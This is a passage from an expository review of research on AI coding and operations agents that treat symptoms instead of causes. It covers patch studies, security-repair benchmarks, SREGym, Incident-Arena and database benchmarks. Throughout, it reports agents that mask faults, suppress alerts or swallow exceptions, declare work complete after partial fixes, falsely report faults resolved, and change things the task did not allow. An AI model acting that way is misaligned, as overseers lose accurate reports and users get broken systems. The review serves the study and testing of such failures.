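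Kumushi therefore first collects a wider set of candidates. It fuzzes the crashing input for 12 hours, keeps the variants that still crash the program, and records every function that runs before each crash. Different variants tend to reach the same fault by different routes, so their records include functions that a single crash would miss. Kumushi then adds functions that call, or are called by, those on the crash stack, and functions that use the same variables.

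It next scores each candidate. Every kind of evidence has a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on the type of crash. Kumushi groups related evidence into families, because several records of the same event shouldn't count as independent evidence. The score of a family is

family score = min(cap, w₁ + α × (w₂ + w₃ + …))

Here w₁ is the largest weight in the family and α is a fraction that discounts the others. The cap limits how much one family can contribute. Kumushi combines the families as follows:

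total score = 1 − (1 − score of family 1) × (1 − score of family 2) × …

If we treat each family score as the probability that that family's evidence points to the right function, and assume the families are independent, the total is the probability that at least one family's evidence does.

In an example from the paper, a program crashes because it uses memory that it has already released. The function `do_close` appears on the crash stack (weight 0.85) and in the records of where the program released the memory (0.90) and reserved it (0.65). With α at 0.25, the memory family comes to 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 1.06, which the cap reduces to 0.95. The function's total score is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925. A function that appears only on the crash stack scores 0.85, and one with only memory evidence can't exceed 0.95. Kumushi thus gives higher scores to functions with several kinds of evidence than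 to functions with a lot of one kind.

The agent receives the code of the 20 highest-ranked functions. It then reads and edits the program until a patch compiles, stops the original crash and passes the developers' tests. Codex had neither the ranked functions nor the guidelines, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the difference in results.

### The main kinds of symptom fix

Wang, Basque and colleagues sorted the 57 symptom fixes into nine kinds, four of which account for 45 of them. To see how the kinds differ, suppose an image viewer crashes on a damaged file that gives the picture's width as zero. The function that reads the file accepts the zero, and another function later divides by it. A fix for the cause would make the reading function reject the file.

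| Kind | What it would do in the image viewer | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-site guard | Skip the division if the width is zero | 13 | 7 |
| Downstream guard | Check the width in one function that uses it, while others remain exposed | 4 | 5 |
| Value masking | Replace a width of zero with 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tolerance of corrupt state | Build the picture with its impossible width, then notice and discard it | 4 | 4 |
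| Five other kinds | For example, reject only files that look like the one that crashed | 9 | 3 |

All of these changes stop the reported crash, but the reading function still accepts a width of zero, so any other part of the viewer that relies on the width can fail. Value masking may be the hardest to notice, because the viewer then displays a wrong picture instead of crashing.

The crash-site guard was the most common kind of symptom fix for both tools, probably because the crash report points to that line. Codex wrote almost twice as many of these guards as Kumushi. The most common root-cause fix was also a check. In 85 of the 248 root-cause fixes, the agent added a test that a position or length was within bounds before the program used it. A check fixes the root cause if it enforces the rule that the program had broken, so a reviewer has to know the rule to judge the fix.

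### Two patches to the same line of libxml2

One of the 178 bugs was in libxml2, a widely used library that reads XML files. As it reads, the library tracks where the text begins and its current position in the text, called the cursor. The cursor should never point before the beginning of the text. Programmers call a rule that must always hold, like this one, an invariant.

The crash involves three functions. When the library fails to get more memory, a halting function stops the parser (the part that reads the text) and points both the cursor and the beginning of the input at an empty string. A second function, which reads names, finds no more text and moves the cursor back by one character, which puts it outside the string. A third function tries to read the character there, which crashes the program.

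Both agents changed the code around the line that moves the cursor back. Codex added one check that returns early if the parser is marked as finished, and another that resets the cursor if the parser finished while loading more text. Kumushi changed the step itself so the cursor moves back by one character or by its distance from the beginning of the text, whichever is smaller.

| Situation | Cursor before | Original code | Codex's patch | Kumushi's patch |
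|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reading | 1005 | 1004 | 1004 | 1004 |
| Halted and marked as finished | 1000 | 999 | Returns early | 1000 |
| Halted but not yet marked as finished | 1000 | 999 | 999 | 1000 |

Kumushi's patch enforces the invariant in every parser state. Codex's patch works only if the cursor cannot go wrong before the parser is marked as finished. The raters labelled Kumushi's patch a root-cause fix and Codex's patch a symptom fix that tolerates corrupt state.

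This is a close call. Twelve hours of fuzzing found no input that crashed the program with Codex's patch, so the last row of the table comes from reasoning about the code. Kumushi's patch also leaves the halting function alone, and it limits a value, which looks a lot like value masking. But it prevents the bad position from arising instead of changing it afterwards, as value masking would.

The records of the two runs help explain the patches. Kumushi's ranking had put the halting function near the top, so the agent saw at the start how the cursor and the beginning came to coincide. Codex worked backwards from the crash, searched for other places that move the cursor back, found only one, and took this as proof that the bug was there. It never opened the halting function, although the crash report named the file that contains it. Codex's search fits the descriptive definition of premature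 closure.

In another case, a malformed file made the audio library libsndfile write past the end of its memory. While reasoning about the bug, Codex stated the correct repair, which was to check the file's block size when opening it. But after reading a lot of related code, it put most of its checks in the decoding loop, where the crash happened. PatchAgent had a similar problem with nine of the 24 bugs it failed to patch in any of ten attempts. It looked at the correct line, then edited something else. Trouble keeping track of a long search can explain these cases better than missing knowledge can.

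Codex did better on a bug in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. The fault was in the compiler, which translates a program into simple instructions, and the crash came later, when mruby ran them. All of Kumushi's evidence starts from the crash, and none of it led back to the compiler, so Kumushi added a guard at the crash site. Codex wrote a tool to inspect the instructions, found that one of them was a byte out of place, and traced this to a missing check in the compiler.

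### Security fixes that leave the hole open

Security fixes are an especially hard test, because a vulnerable program may work normally until somebody attacks it. In *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find and repair vulnerabilities that other AI agents had planted in 353 small projects. The nine models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests checked whether each repaired project withstood attacks and still worked. The best agent passed them on 28% of the tasks.

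Luo and colleagues also reviewed one patch for each task. Of the 100 reviewed patches that had passed the tests, security experts judged eight incomplete. The true number may be higher, because the experts saw a patch only if two ratings by a language model differed by more than 20 points out of 100. They did not see any incomplete patches that the model rated as complete both times.

Among 253 failed attempts, the most common problem (38%) was that the agent repaired only some of the affected functions or paths. Another 23% targeted the wrong cause, mechanism or place in the code. A partial repair leaves a hole that an attacker can use, but it isn't always a symptom fix, since the agent may have understood the fault and missed one of the places where it occurs.

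In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for silent failures, their term for code that passes its functional checks but still contains a vulnerability. They ran seven agent systems on 150 tasks and obtained 1,030 usable results. Automatic security checks flagged 252 of these, and manual review confirmed 170.

In the most common pattern, with 42 cases, the agent kept the dangerous operation and changed the code around it. In one task, a program ran an operating system command built from user-supplied text, so a user could add a second command. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but left the operation unchanged, so a short malicious command would still get through. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

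In another 36 cases, the agent added a real defence that an attacker could bypass. These two patterns come closest to symptom fixes. In 52 other cases, the agent introduced a new vulnerability, which is a different problem. Some of the systems had a separate agent review the code, but in the confirmed cases the reviewer did not stop the vulnerability.

The study is more useful for learning what forms such failures take than how often they occur. Every system ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In 85 of the 150 tasks, the agents had to rewrite a short piece of insecure code securely rather than repair a known vulnerability in a real project. Bai and colleagues also chose later tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen, so the 170 failures in 1,030 results aren't an estimate of the usual rate.

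### Swallowed exceptions

In most programming languages, code can report an error by raising an exception. If a function can't save an order, for example, it raises an exception, and the program stops unless other code catches the exception and deals with it. Programmers say that code swallows an exception when it catches the exception and carries on as if nothing had happened.

An agent can easily close a ticket about a crash by catching the exception without fixing its cause. If a checkout page crashes whenever the database is full, the agent can catch the exception, log it and return "ok". The page no longer crashes, but the customer sees a confirmation for an order that the shop never saved. Like alert suppression, this patch hides the failure, but it also hides it from the customer.

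In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) tested whether AI-written code conceals failures more often than human code. Parris wrote a scanner that looks for code likely to conceal failures and ran it on 955 files written by coding agents and 955 written by people. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in the agents' code and 0.242 in the human code, a ratio of 1.8. The gap was largest for exception handling, with 263 findings in the agents' code and 185 in the human code. The two groups were about equal on most of the other reported checks, but the human files had more problems with background tasks (96 against 80).

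The result needs independent replication. Parris is the study's only author and designed the scanner to find the pattern that the study's hypothesis predicted. The scanner flags suspicious code, which may be harmless in context. Parris matched the two groups by programming language and file size but not by the code's purpose, and networking code has many more errors to catch than code that draws a menu. In an earlier comparison of 300 files per group, the gap was smaller (0.267 against 0.203).

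The files also contained all kinds of code, not just repairs, so the study doesn't show how often agents swallow an exception to close a ticket. Parris suggests that the habit comes from training, because people who rate code penalise a crash more than a wrong result that raises no error. This is plausible, given that models also learn to game tests during training, but the comparison can't confirm it. That would require an experiment with the same model before and after training on such ratings.

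### Human developers do it too

Developers, too, often fix only the symptom. Wang, Basque and colleagues cite several studies that found this in security patches, even when the developers knew the code well. The team therefore gave its raters the developers' patches only as a reference and did not treat them as correct. As a result, there is no human rate to compare with the 22% for Codex and 15% for Kumushi. The same raters could easily provide one by labeling the developers' patches without knowing who wrote them.

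METR's study does include a human baseline, though for the broader question of whether maintainers would accept a patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had already been merged. Many of the rejections were probably a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable. But the 68% figure shows that a rejection rate for agents means little without a rate for people.

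Some reviewers now ask agents about causes, as they have long asked human colleagues. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) describes a case in which GitHub's Copilot agent proposed a fix for .NET, Microsoft's software platform, and the lead developer asked, "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" Answering that question takes time. Wang, Basque and colleagues estimate that expert assessment takes about 16 minutes per patch, so three ratings for each of their 305 patches would have taken some 240 hours.

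## Symptom fixes in running systems

In a running test system, researchers can replace some of this expert judgement with a program that checks whether a fault they planted is still there after the agent finishes. SREGym, the set of 90 test failures mentioned earlier, works this way.

### Ninety planted failures

Clark and colleagues create each failure in a live Kubernetes cluster that contains an application, such as a hotel booking site or a social network, along with its databases and simulated user traffic. To plant a fault, they might give a service the wrong network port, delete a setting it needs, install a buggy version of its code, or make the operating system return errors when a program reads from a disk. The largest application has 40 services, far fewer than the thousands that a big internet company runs.

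Production systems also have small problems unrelated to the outage, so the researchers tested the agents with and without such noise. In the noisy runs, their software started two disturbances every five minutes, such as a crashing pod or a slow network connection, and each ended on its own after two minutes.

An agent first submits a written diagnosis. It then changes the system and reports when it has finished, without learning whether the diagnosis was right.

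A language model judges the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions: three on whether the agent found the right component, three on whether it found the right mechanism (for example, the wrong port number), and three on whether it described the extent of the failure correctly. A diagnosis needs seven of the nine to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's judgments closely matched a human expert's (0.90, where 1 is perfect).

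A separate oracle, written for each problem, judges the fix. It uses user requests and the state of the cluster to check that the planted fault is resolved and the system is healthy. Clark and colleagues call a pass "mitigation", which here means a repair. The oracle may pass repairs that don't last. In a comparison of benchmarks, Fu and colleagues list SREGym among those with no stated second check after a wait or a restart, although Clark and colleagues describe an oracle for overloads that keeps checking for a relapse.

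The study tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, along with STRATUS, the system whose restarts cleared the alerts in ITBench. Each attempted every problem three times under each condition.

| Agent and model | Noise | Diagnosis right | Fault repaired | Both | Share of repairs after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 30% |
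| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% | 35% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 32% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 38.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% | 36% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 20% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 16% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% | 26% |

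(The last column follows from the others.)

Devin Oncall later scored 100%, so these success rates no longer describe the best agents, but the runs still show how diagnosis and repair are related. Noise reduced correct diagnoses by 10 or 11 points for every pair except STRATUS with Kimi K2.5, which had the fewest correct diagnoses without noise. Noise barely affected repairs, except for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time in the noisy runs.

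### Repairs after a wrong diagnosis

Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 made 270 attempts. Its diagnosis was right in 166 of them (61.5%) and wrong in 104. It then repaired the fault in 148 of the 166 cases (89.2%) and in 64 of the 104 (which also happens to be 61.5%). So 64 of its 212 repairs, about 30%, followed a wrong diagnosis. The same calculation in percentages is

share = P(wrong diagnosis) × P(repair after a wrong diagnosis) / P(repair) = 0.385 × 0.615 / 0.785 = 0.30

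Claude Code repaired the fault in 164 of the 196 attempts where its diagnosis was right and in 40 of the 74 where it was wrong, so 40 of its 204 repairs (20%) followed a wrong diagnosis. Codex repaired the fault in 144 of the 189 attempts where its diagnosis was right and in 28 of the 81 where it was wrong, so 28 of its 172 repairs (16%) followed a wrong diagnosis.

The oracle found that the fault was gone in these cases, so the agent had fixed the cause and not just the symptom. Clark and colleagues give two explanations. Sometimes the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied an action that usually works, without understanding the cause. In other cases it saw that the failure persisted, dropped its first diagnosis and tried something else. Presumably a diagnosis can also fail the nine questions and still be good enough to act on, for example if it names the right setting but blames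 too many services.

The records of STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 suggest that self-correction matters for repair after a wrong diagnosis. Without noise, it averaged 3.8 attempts at a fix after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. It also ran 66 read commands while fixing after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17 after a right one. With noise, it often ran out of time and averaged 1.5 to 1.6 attempts whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. Its repair rate after a wrong diagnosis was 61.5% without noise and 44.3% with it.

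The share of repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis is much higher for difficult failures. Thirteen of the 90 problems involve kinds of failure that older benchmarks lack, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 made 23 repairs on these problems without noise, and 16 of them followed a wrong diagnosis. The same was true of 18 of Claude Code's 29 repairs and 10 of Codex's 16. An engineer who relied on the agent's first diagnosis would have been misinformed about most of these repaired failures. If that diagnosis goes into the incident record, the next engineer or agent to see the same symptom may start from it.

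If SREGym's oracle works, every symptom fix counts as a failed repair, so an agent's failure rate is the upper limit on its rate of symptom fixes. Without noise, the failure rate was 21% for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, 24% for Claude Code and 36% for Codex. The true rates of symptom fixes could be far lower, because an agent also fails if it runs out of time or changes something irrelevant while users still get errors. To count symptom fixes, Clark and colleagues would have to report how many failed runs ended with the symptom gone and the agent declaring the work complete. Fu and colleagues report something closer to this count. In their incidents with several causes, agents declared the work complete in 549 of the 595 runs in which they had made only part of the necessary fix.

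### Stopping at the first anomaly

Clark and colleagues read the agents' runs and found that in every one, the agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause of the failure, even if it was noise or a harmless feature of the application.

In one problem, the researchers deleted a setting that the frontend of an online shop needs to send requests. Neither STRATUS nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any run. STRATUS noticed that another program had a low memory limit, Claude Code focused on the software that collects traces, and each submitted what it had found as the root cause. Raising the memory limit would be a wrong fix but not a symptom fix, because the shop's requests would still fail. This mistake is less dangerous than a symptom fix because anyone who tries to use the shop will notice the failure.

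The agents sometimes had the right evidence and didn't use it. In another problem, the researchers changed a database's password while the system was running, so a service that depended on the database couldn't log in and crashed. Agents often blamed a lack of memory because the service's memory limit was low. But they had also seen that the service could reach the database over the network and that only the login failed, which points to the password rather than memory. In one run, the agent mentioned the command that sets the password several times but still anchored on memory as the cause.

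This habit may explain much of the drop in correct diagnoses when there is noise, since the agent has more anomalies to find before the real fault. In several cases, the agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated to the noise it was pursuing.

### A failing disk and a self-sustaining overload

Agents had particular trouble when the fault lay beneath the application. In one problem, one machine's disk occasionally returns errors when a program reads a file. The databases on that machine crash with the message "input/output error", and the services that depend on them start to fail.

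STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex each did three runs without noise. None of their diagnoses satisfied more than two of the nine questions, and none identified the mechanism. The agents blamed dropped connections, too much user traffic or an application that handled read errors badly. None suggested looking at the operating system's log or the disk's health data, which engineers routinely check when they see this message.

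If a failing disk causes intermittent read errors, patching the application to retry failed reads would be a symptom fix. The retries would probably work for a while because the errors are intermittent, but the disk could get worse unnoticed. An agent can't replace the disk, but it could move the databases to another machine and report the fault.

The overloads are harder to classify because they have more than one cause. The booking application from the first section, with its short timeouts and many retries, is an example. To build these problems, Clark and colleagues combine a bad application setting, which triggers the overload, with a limit on the application's processor time or memory. The limit produces no error messages, so an agent finds it only by reading the configuration.

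Agents reliably found the bad setting but almost never the restriction, and no agent named both as causes. In the one run where Codex found the restriction, it dismissed the setting as a consequence. Agents still sometimes got the system working again by correcting the setting and restarting the services. That can count as a repair, but the restriction remains, and a different trigger could overload the system again.

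In another overload, a bad setting made programs clear out unused memory far too often. One agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between the frontend and a service that finished its work in microseconds. It concluded that someone had added a network rule that delayed traffic by about 150 milliseconds in each direction, but no such rule existed. The agent proposed fixes for the supposed rule and never restarted the services, so the overload continued. It had reason to suspect the network, since the delay did occur outside the measured work, but it never looked at the setting that caused the delay.

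### The right diagnosis and the wrong action

An agent can also find the cause and then choose an action that doesn't remove it. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with R2Act, a benchmark of 302 recorded incidents from a demonstration online shop, with eight types of fault in six services. A model receives the logs, metrics and cluster state, names the faulty service and fault type, and then selects a recovery action and its target. The researchers compare this plan with a list of valid ones.

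Five models that retrieved reference material before answering found the faulty service in 91.4 to 99.7% of incidents. Even when they correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5 to 62.0% of their plans were invalid. For the same models without retrieval, the range was 59.1 to 75.3%.

A control experiment makes these figures less alarming. Qi and colleagues gave the correct diagnosis of every incident to a fixed rule that assigns one action to each type of fault, such as a restart for a failed pod. The rule's plans were invalid in 40.1% of cases, about the same as for the best model. So knowing the service and the type of fault often isn't enough to determine a valid plan, which may also have to specify, for example, the route or dependency that needs attention.

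Faults in DNS, the system that translates a service's name into a network address, account for much of the gap. They made up 96 of the 302 incidents, and none of the five models produced a valid plan for any of them, although the models usually identified the service. On the other 206 incidents, the best model's plans were valid 88% of the time. In a later test of one model, the plans for DNS faults often left out the dependency that needed repair.

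A plan's validity in R2Act also doesn't reliably show whether it fixes a symptom or the cause. Restarting a service whose DNS lookups fail is invalid, but it would be a symptom fix only if the restart made the errors disappear for a while. Raising the memory limit is the accepted answer to high memory pressure, but in the leaking service from the first section it would only postpone the crash. The higher limit is reasonable in R2Act because its faults come from a tool that disturbs the system from outside, so there is no leak to find.

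Qi and colleagues also ran one model's plans on a live cluster. They counted a recovery only if the plan was on the list of valid ones and the shop was healthy within 75 seconds. All 146 valid plans succeeded. This count excludes the 156 invalid plans, which would have been more informative about symptom fixes because some of them may also have made the shop look healthy.

SREGym's agents did better after a correct diagnosis than the models in R2Act. Without noise, they failed to repair the fault in 11% (STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6) to 32% (STRATUS with Kimi K2.5) of the cases they had diagnosed correctly. One likely reason is that they could see when an action hadn't worked and try another, while R2Act's models had to commit to a plan without testing it.

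### Agents and database administrators

Unlike these benchmarks, *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a human reference. It compares eight automated systems with human database administrators on 106 problems created in running PostgreSQL databases. A system passes if the database measurably recovers or the fault is gone, and if the system did nothing unsafe along the way. The administrators passed 99 of the 106 problems (93.4%), and the best automated system passed 19 (17.9%).

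Across all 848 automated runs, the diagnosis was right in 32.7%, the outcome was good in 19.6%, and the outcome was both good and safe in 12.4%. Even if every good outcome followed a right diagnosis, at least 40% of the right diagnoses did not lead to recovery. The gap between people and agents is large, but it doesn't measure how much more often agents treat symptoms, because a person or an agent can pass by safely restoring the database with the fault still in place, and an agent that breaks something fails even if it removed the fault.

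More recent models still find such work difficult. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DiagDBench*, tested eight agents on 454 database problems. The best, based on GPT-6 Astra, scored 56 out of 100, and most scored below 45. These are points rather than percentages of problems solved. Seventy per cent of the score depends on how fast the user's queries run after the fix, and the rest on a language model's assessment of the written diagnosis. If r is the time the queries take after the fix divided by the time they took before the fault, and they are still slower than normal, the speed score is

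speed score = 80 − 10 × (r − 1)

An agent gets 80 points if the database is back to normal (r = 1) and 60 if queries still take three times as long as normal. The score falls to zero if the queries fail or take at least eight times as long. An agent that removes the worst symptom but leaves the database at a third of its usual speed therefore still gets most of the points.

The clearest example of treating a symptom in any of these benchmarks is a run that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail. In a film database, an unfinished transaction held a lock, and other queries queued behind it. Four programs also kept submitting large updates, and eight others ran heavy analyses. The agent, again based on GPT-6 Astra, found the locks and ended the sessions responsible. It also recognised that the updates kept coming back, but it did not find out which program was sending them. Instead, it spent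 four rounds ending individual connections, which the program then replaced. The database became only slightly faster.

A human administrator who reviewed the run wrote that the agent should have traced the updates to their source and limited them there. The reviewer also objected to ending active sessions, which could interrupt somebody's work.

Zhao and colleagues say that agents tend to stop once the obvious blocking is gone, without checking whether anything is still slow. They also found that in 56% of this agent's unsatisfactory results, the queries ran correctly but took more than 20% longer than before the fault. This is what we would expect if agents often removed one cause and left another, although the fix itself could also have slowed the database.

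### Eight incidents in production

Planted faults can't show how often symptom fixes happen in real systems. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes eight database incidents over ten days at a large company, in a system that sends marketing messages to hundreds of thousands of customers. The company's engineers investigated them using Claude Code, mostly with DeepSeek, an openly available model, and partly with Claude Opus.

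The agent's first fix or explanation was wrong in five incidents and held up in two. In the remaining one, it removed only the symptom. A program kept running out of memory and crashing because it loaded an entire audience of customers at once. The first fix raised the memory limit from 2 to 4 gigabytes and gave the program more processor time. The crashes stopped, but the program still loaded everything at once. This is almost the same change as in the leaking service example, except that this program's memory use depends on the size of the audience, not on how long it has been running. The company's customer base grew from about 330,000 to 587,000 in the months around these incidents, so the program may soon need more memory than the new limit allows.

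Once the crashes stopped, another failure became visible. Part of the system was waiting for a lock that it already held. The agent released the lock earlier, but errors kept appearing in the logs. The problem was fixed only by the third change, which stopped that part of the system from holding the lock at all.

All five incidents that the agent first misdiagnosed depended on several processes running at the same time, and it couldn't reproduce them on a developer's machine. It also couldn't query the production database, so it wrote each query and waited for an engineer to run it, by which time the lock it was investigating might be gone. Pinto therefore blames missing access more than poor reasoning. The agent's wrong guesses fit the evidence it had seen, but in four of the five incidents it also made a reasoning error, such as anchoring on an early cause.

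Eight incidents with one symptom fix are far too few to estimate a rate. Pinto also directed the agent's work and later classified its mistakes alone, and an AI agent had written much of the system's code. But the five wrong starts were discovered because the failures continued after the fix or measurements contradicted the explanation. The memory fix gave no such warning, because the crashes it targeted stopped.

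## Tests that tell a repair from a symptom fix

The engineers in Pinto's study could have tested the memory fix by giving the program an audience several times as large and checking whether it crashed again. A restart or an hour of normal work would not have revealed that the fix only treated a symptom. Every check detects some symptom fixes and misses others, so a pass means little until we know which ones it can detect.

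### Eight checks on the leaking service

The leaking service from the first section gains 50 MB an hour and crashes at 2,000 MB. The table shows which of the three symptom fixes each check would expose if an engineer ran it immediately after the change.

| Check | Alert limit raised | Restart every 24 hours | Memory limit raised to 4,000 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the 30 hours of requests that led to the crash, at normal speed | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
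| Restart the process and see whether it is healthy | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Watch the service for three minutes under normal load | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vary the input by sending 80 hours of requests within 12 hours | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Look for the missing instruction in the code | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Compare the alert settings with those before the incident | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
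| Grade the written diagnosis | Depends on the ticket | Depends on the ticket | Depends on the ticket |
| Ask an expert to review the change | Probably exposed | Probably exposed | Probably exposed |

For faults in code, the usual way to apply the trigger again is a reproduction test. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes a system whose repair agents have to find or write a small test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards. The test has to fail first because a test that passes on the broken program isn't testing the fault. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 39 studies and benchmarks, points out that such a test may still cover only one example of the required behaviour. If the agent writes the test, the test may also reflect the same misreading that led to the wrong patch.

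A passing test on the source code doesn't show that the running service has recovered. The absence of new failures isn't proof either, according to *Linglong Agent Service*, because the trigger may not have come up again or someone may have suppressed the alert.

Three minutes of normal load add only 2.5 MB to the leaking process, which is too little to notice, and waiting for a crash takes up to 70 hours. Measuring memory use is quicker. After ten hours' worth of requests, it is 500 MB higher under all three symptom fixes, as long as no restart falls in between, and unchanged in the repaired service. However, the engineer has to know to measure memory.

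A restart can expose a different kind of symptom fix, in which an agent corrects a setting in the running program but not in the file the program reads when it starts. The service stays healthy until the next restart, which brings the old setting back. For a memory leak, a restart is a misleading check because it returns memory use to 500 MB and makes the service look repaired.

Sending 80 hours of requests in 12 hours exposes everything in the table, but it runs the service at almost seven times its normal traffic. A service without the leak might also fail under that load, and the engineer would then reject a good repair. Varying the input can also miss many symptom fixes. In the experiment with Kumushi and Codex, 12 hours of fuzzing failed to expose 34 Codex patches that experts labelled as symptom fixes.

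Inspecting the faulty part directly is the most reliable check when somebody knows where the fault is. SREGym's oracles can determine whether a fault is gone because it was planted in a known place. But the inspection has to cover the fault itself. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server had a new identity that no longer matched its record in a central registry. Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped without checking the keys behind that status, which left the outdated record in place. Others corrected the record but made another server unreachable.

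Inspection can also be too strict, because a fault may have more than one good repair. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. The code in 45 of them differed from the developers' own patches, and some changed a different part of the program.

Comparing the monitors before and after a fix catches alert suppression and little else, but it takes little effort. The comparison should also include any tools used to check the fix. Wu and colleagues note that in early experiments with automatic repair, the patched PHP interpreter was used to help determine whether it passed its own tests. An engineer can avoid this by keeping the tests and alert settings where the agent can't edit them.

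A grader who knows about the leak would reject a ticket that blames growing traffic. But an agent can name the leak and still only raise the memory limit. It can also repair a fault it has misdiagnosed, as agents in SREGym did. A test therefore needs both the diagnosis grade and the result of the repair. Expert reviewers can consider all the evidence together, but they are slow and sometimes disagree, as the raters in the Kumushi study did.

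### Two gates and 3,000 trials

Incident-Arena, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, combines several of these checks. Its 20 tasks run in three applications: an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat system with 45 services. The researchers tested ten pairings of a model with a coding agent, three times per task at each reasoning setting. The agent had an hour for each of the 3,000 trials.

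A trial counts as a success only if it passes two gates. For the outcome gate, traffic continues for 180 seconds after the agent finishes, and the service must keep its error rate, response times and share of requests served successfully within the limits measured on a healthy system. The safety gate tests whether the change lasts by restarting the affected service or applying the fault's trigger again. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and that protected data is intact. The agent can't see any of these checks, and no language model is used in the grading.

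The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials (the paper's conclusion says 65% and names GPT-6 Astra). Across all models and settings, 38% of trials (1,139) passed. Some failed trials fall into more than one group.

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The planted fault was still in place | 302 |
| Damage from the fault was still there, such as duplicate records | 507 |
| The change did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
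| The agent finished while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed something the task did not allow | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

In 809 trials, the agent left either the fault or the damage it caused, and in 782 the repair did not last. Each figure is a little over 40% of all failures. Fu and colleagues report 1,948 failures in total, although their pass counts imply 1,861. Both figures can include failures that are not symptom fixes. An agent that corrects the right setting but does not save it has found the cause, and one that leaves duplicate records behind may have removed the fault that produced them.

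A short observation can miss a lot. In Fu and colleagues' tally, 2,129 trials passed the outcome gate, but 990 of them (47%) failed the safety gate. If three minutes of healthy traffic had been the only test, almost twice as many trials would have passed as passed both gates. The proportion is uncertain, because the tally lists 246 trials that failed only the outcome gate, while the paper's text describes at least 340.

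Agents carried out every action of the reference fix in 1,638 trials but passed only 59% of them. Some finished before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog was still clearing. Others kept making changes and broke something. In 145 trials, agents moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. More reasoning made little difference. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate was 39% at the lowest setting and 44% at the highest.

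An agent can test its repair and still wrongly conclude that the fault is gone. In a side experiment, Fu and colleagues altered one task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tested the database by writing to it, and the write had succeeded before the fault returned. The outcome gate rejected all 11. On the original task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 trials.

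### Known repairs, no action and no fault

Researchers have to test the check as well as the agent. If a known good repair fails, the check is too strict or broken. If doing nothing passes, either the check is too weak or the fault disappears by itself. Fu and colleagues ran both controls once on each of their 20 tasks. The known good repair passed every time, and doing nothing failed every time. A known symptom fix, which should fail, would make a good third control. For the leaking service, that could be the higher memory limit.

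The comparison with doing nothing matters most when problems end without help. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents run a live system for 90 minutes while about sixty faults arrive. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, so every problem would disappear even if the agent did nothing. Agents therefore get credit for a repair only if they acted on an affected service and it recovered before the benchmark removed the fault. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100 for grouping alerts, locating faults and repairing them. However, the benchmark checks the faulty code or setting only if no symptom was observed. Otherwise, it counts a fault as repaired when the symptom goes away and stays away, so a well-timed restart might pass.

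Some test cases should contain no fault. An agent that always reports a fault can do well on a benchmark where every case has one, but on real alerts it would "repair" healthy services. ORCA-bench, a set of 1,079 diagnosis tasks by Gong and colleagues (2026), includes 195 cases without a fault. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of 13 benchmarks, it is the only one that fully meets this requirement, and Incident-Arena does not. They also report that the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

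Coding agents have the same difficulty. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models bug reports for ten bugs that had already been fixed, so the correct response was to change nothing. The models submitted a change in 60 to 90% of runs, with GPT-5 doing so least often. Mehta counted every submitted change as an error, even though some may have been harmless. The bug reports may also have led the models to assume there was a bug, but a false alert could do the same to a troubleshooting agent.

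### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can name the right cause without having established it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They planted 754 faults in two demonstration applications, confirmed that each had taken effect, and saved the output of the diagnostic tools. Every agent then investigated the same saved incidents, choosing which tools to use, and named the faulty component and the type of fault.

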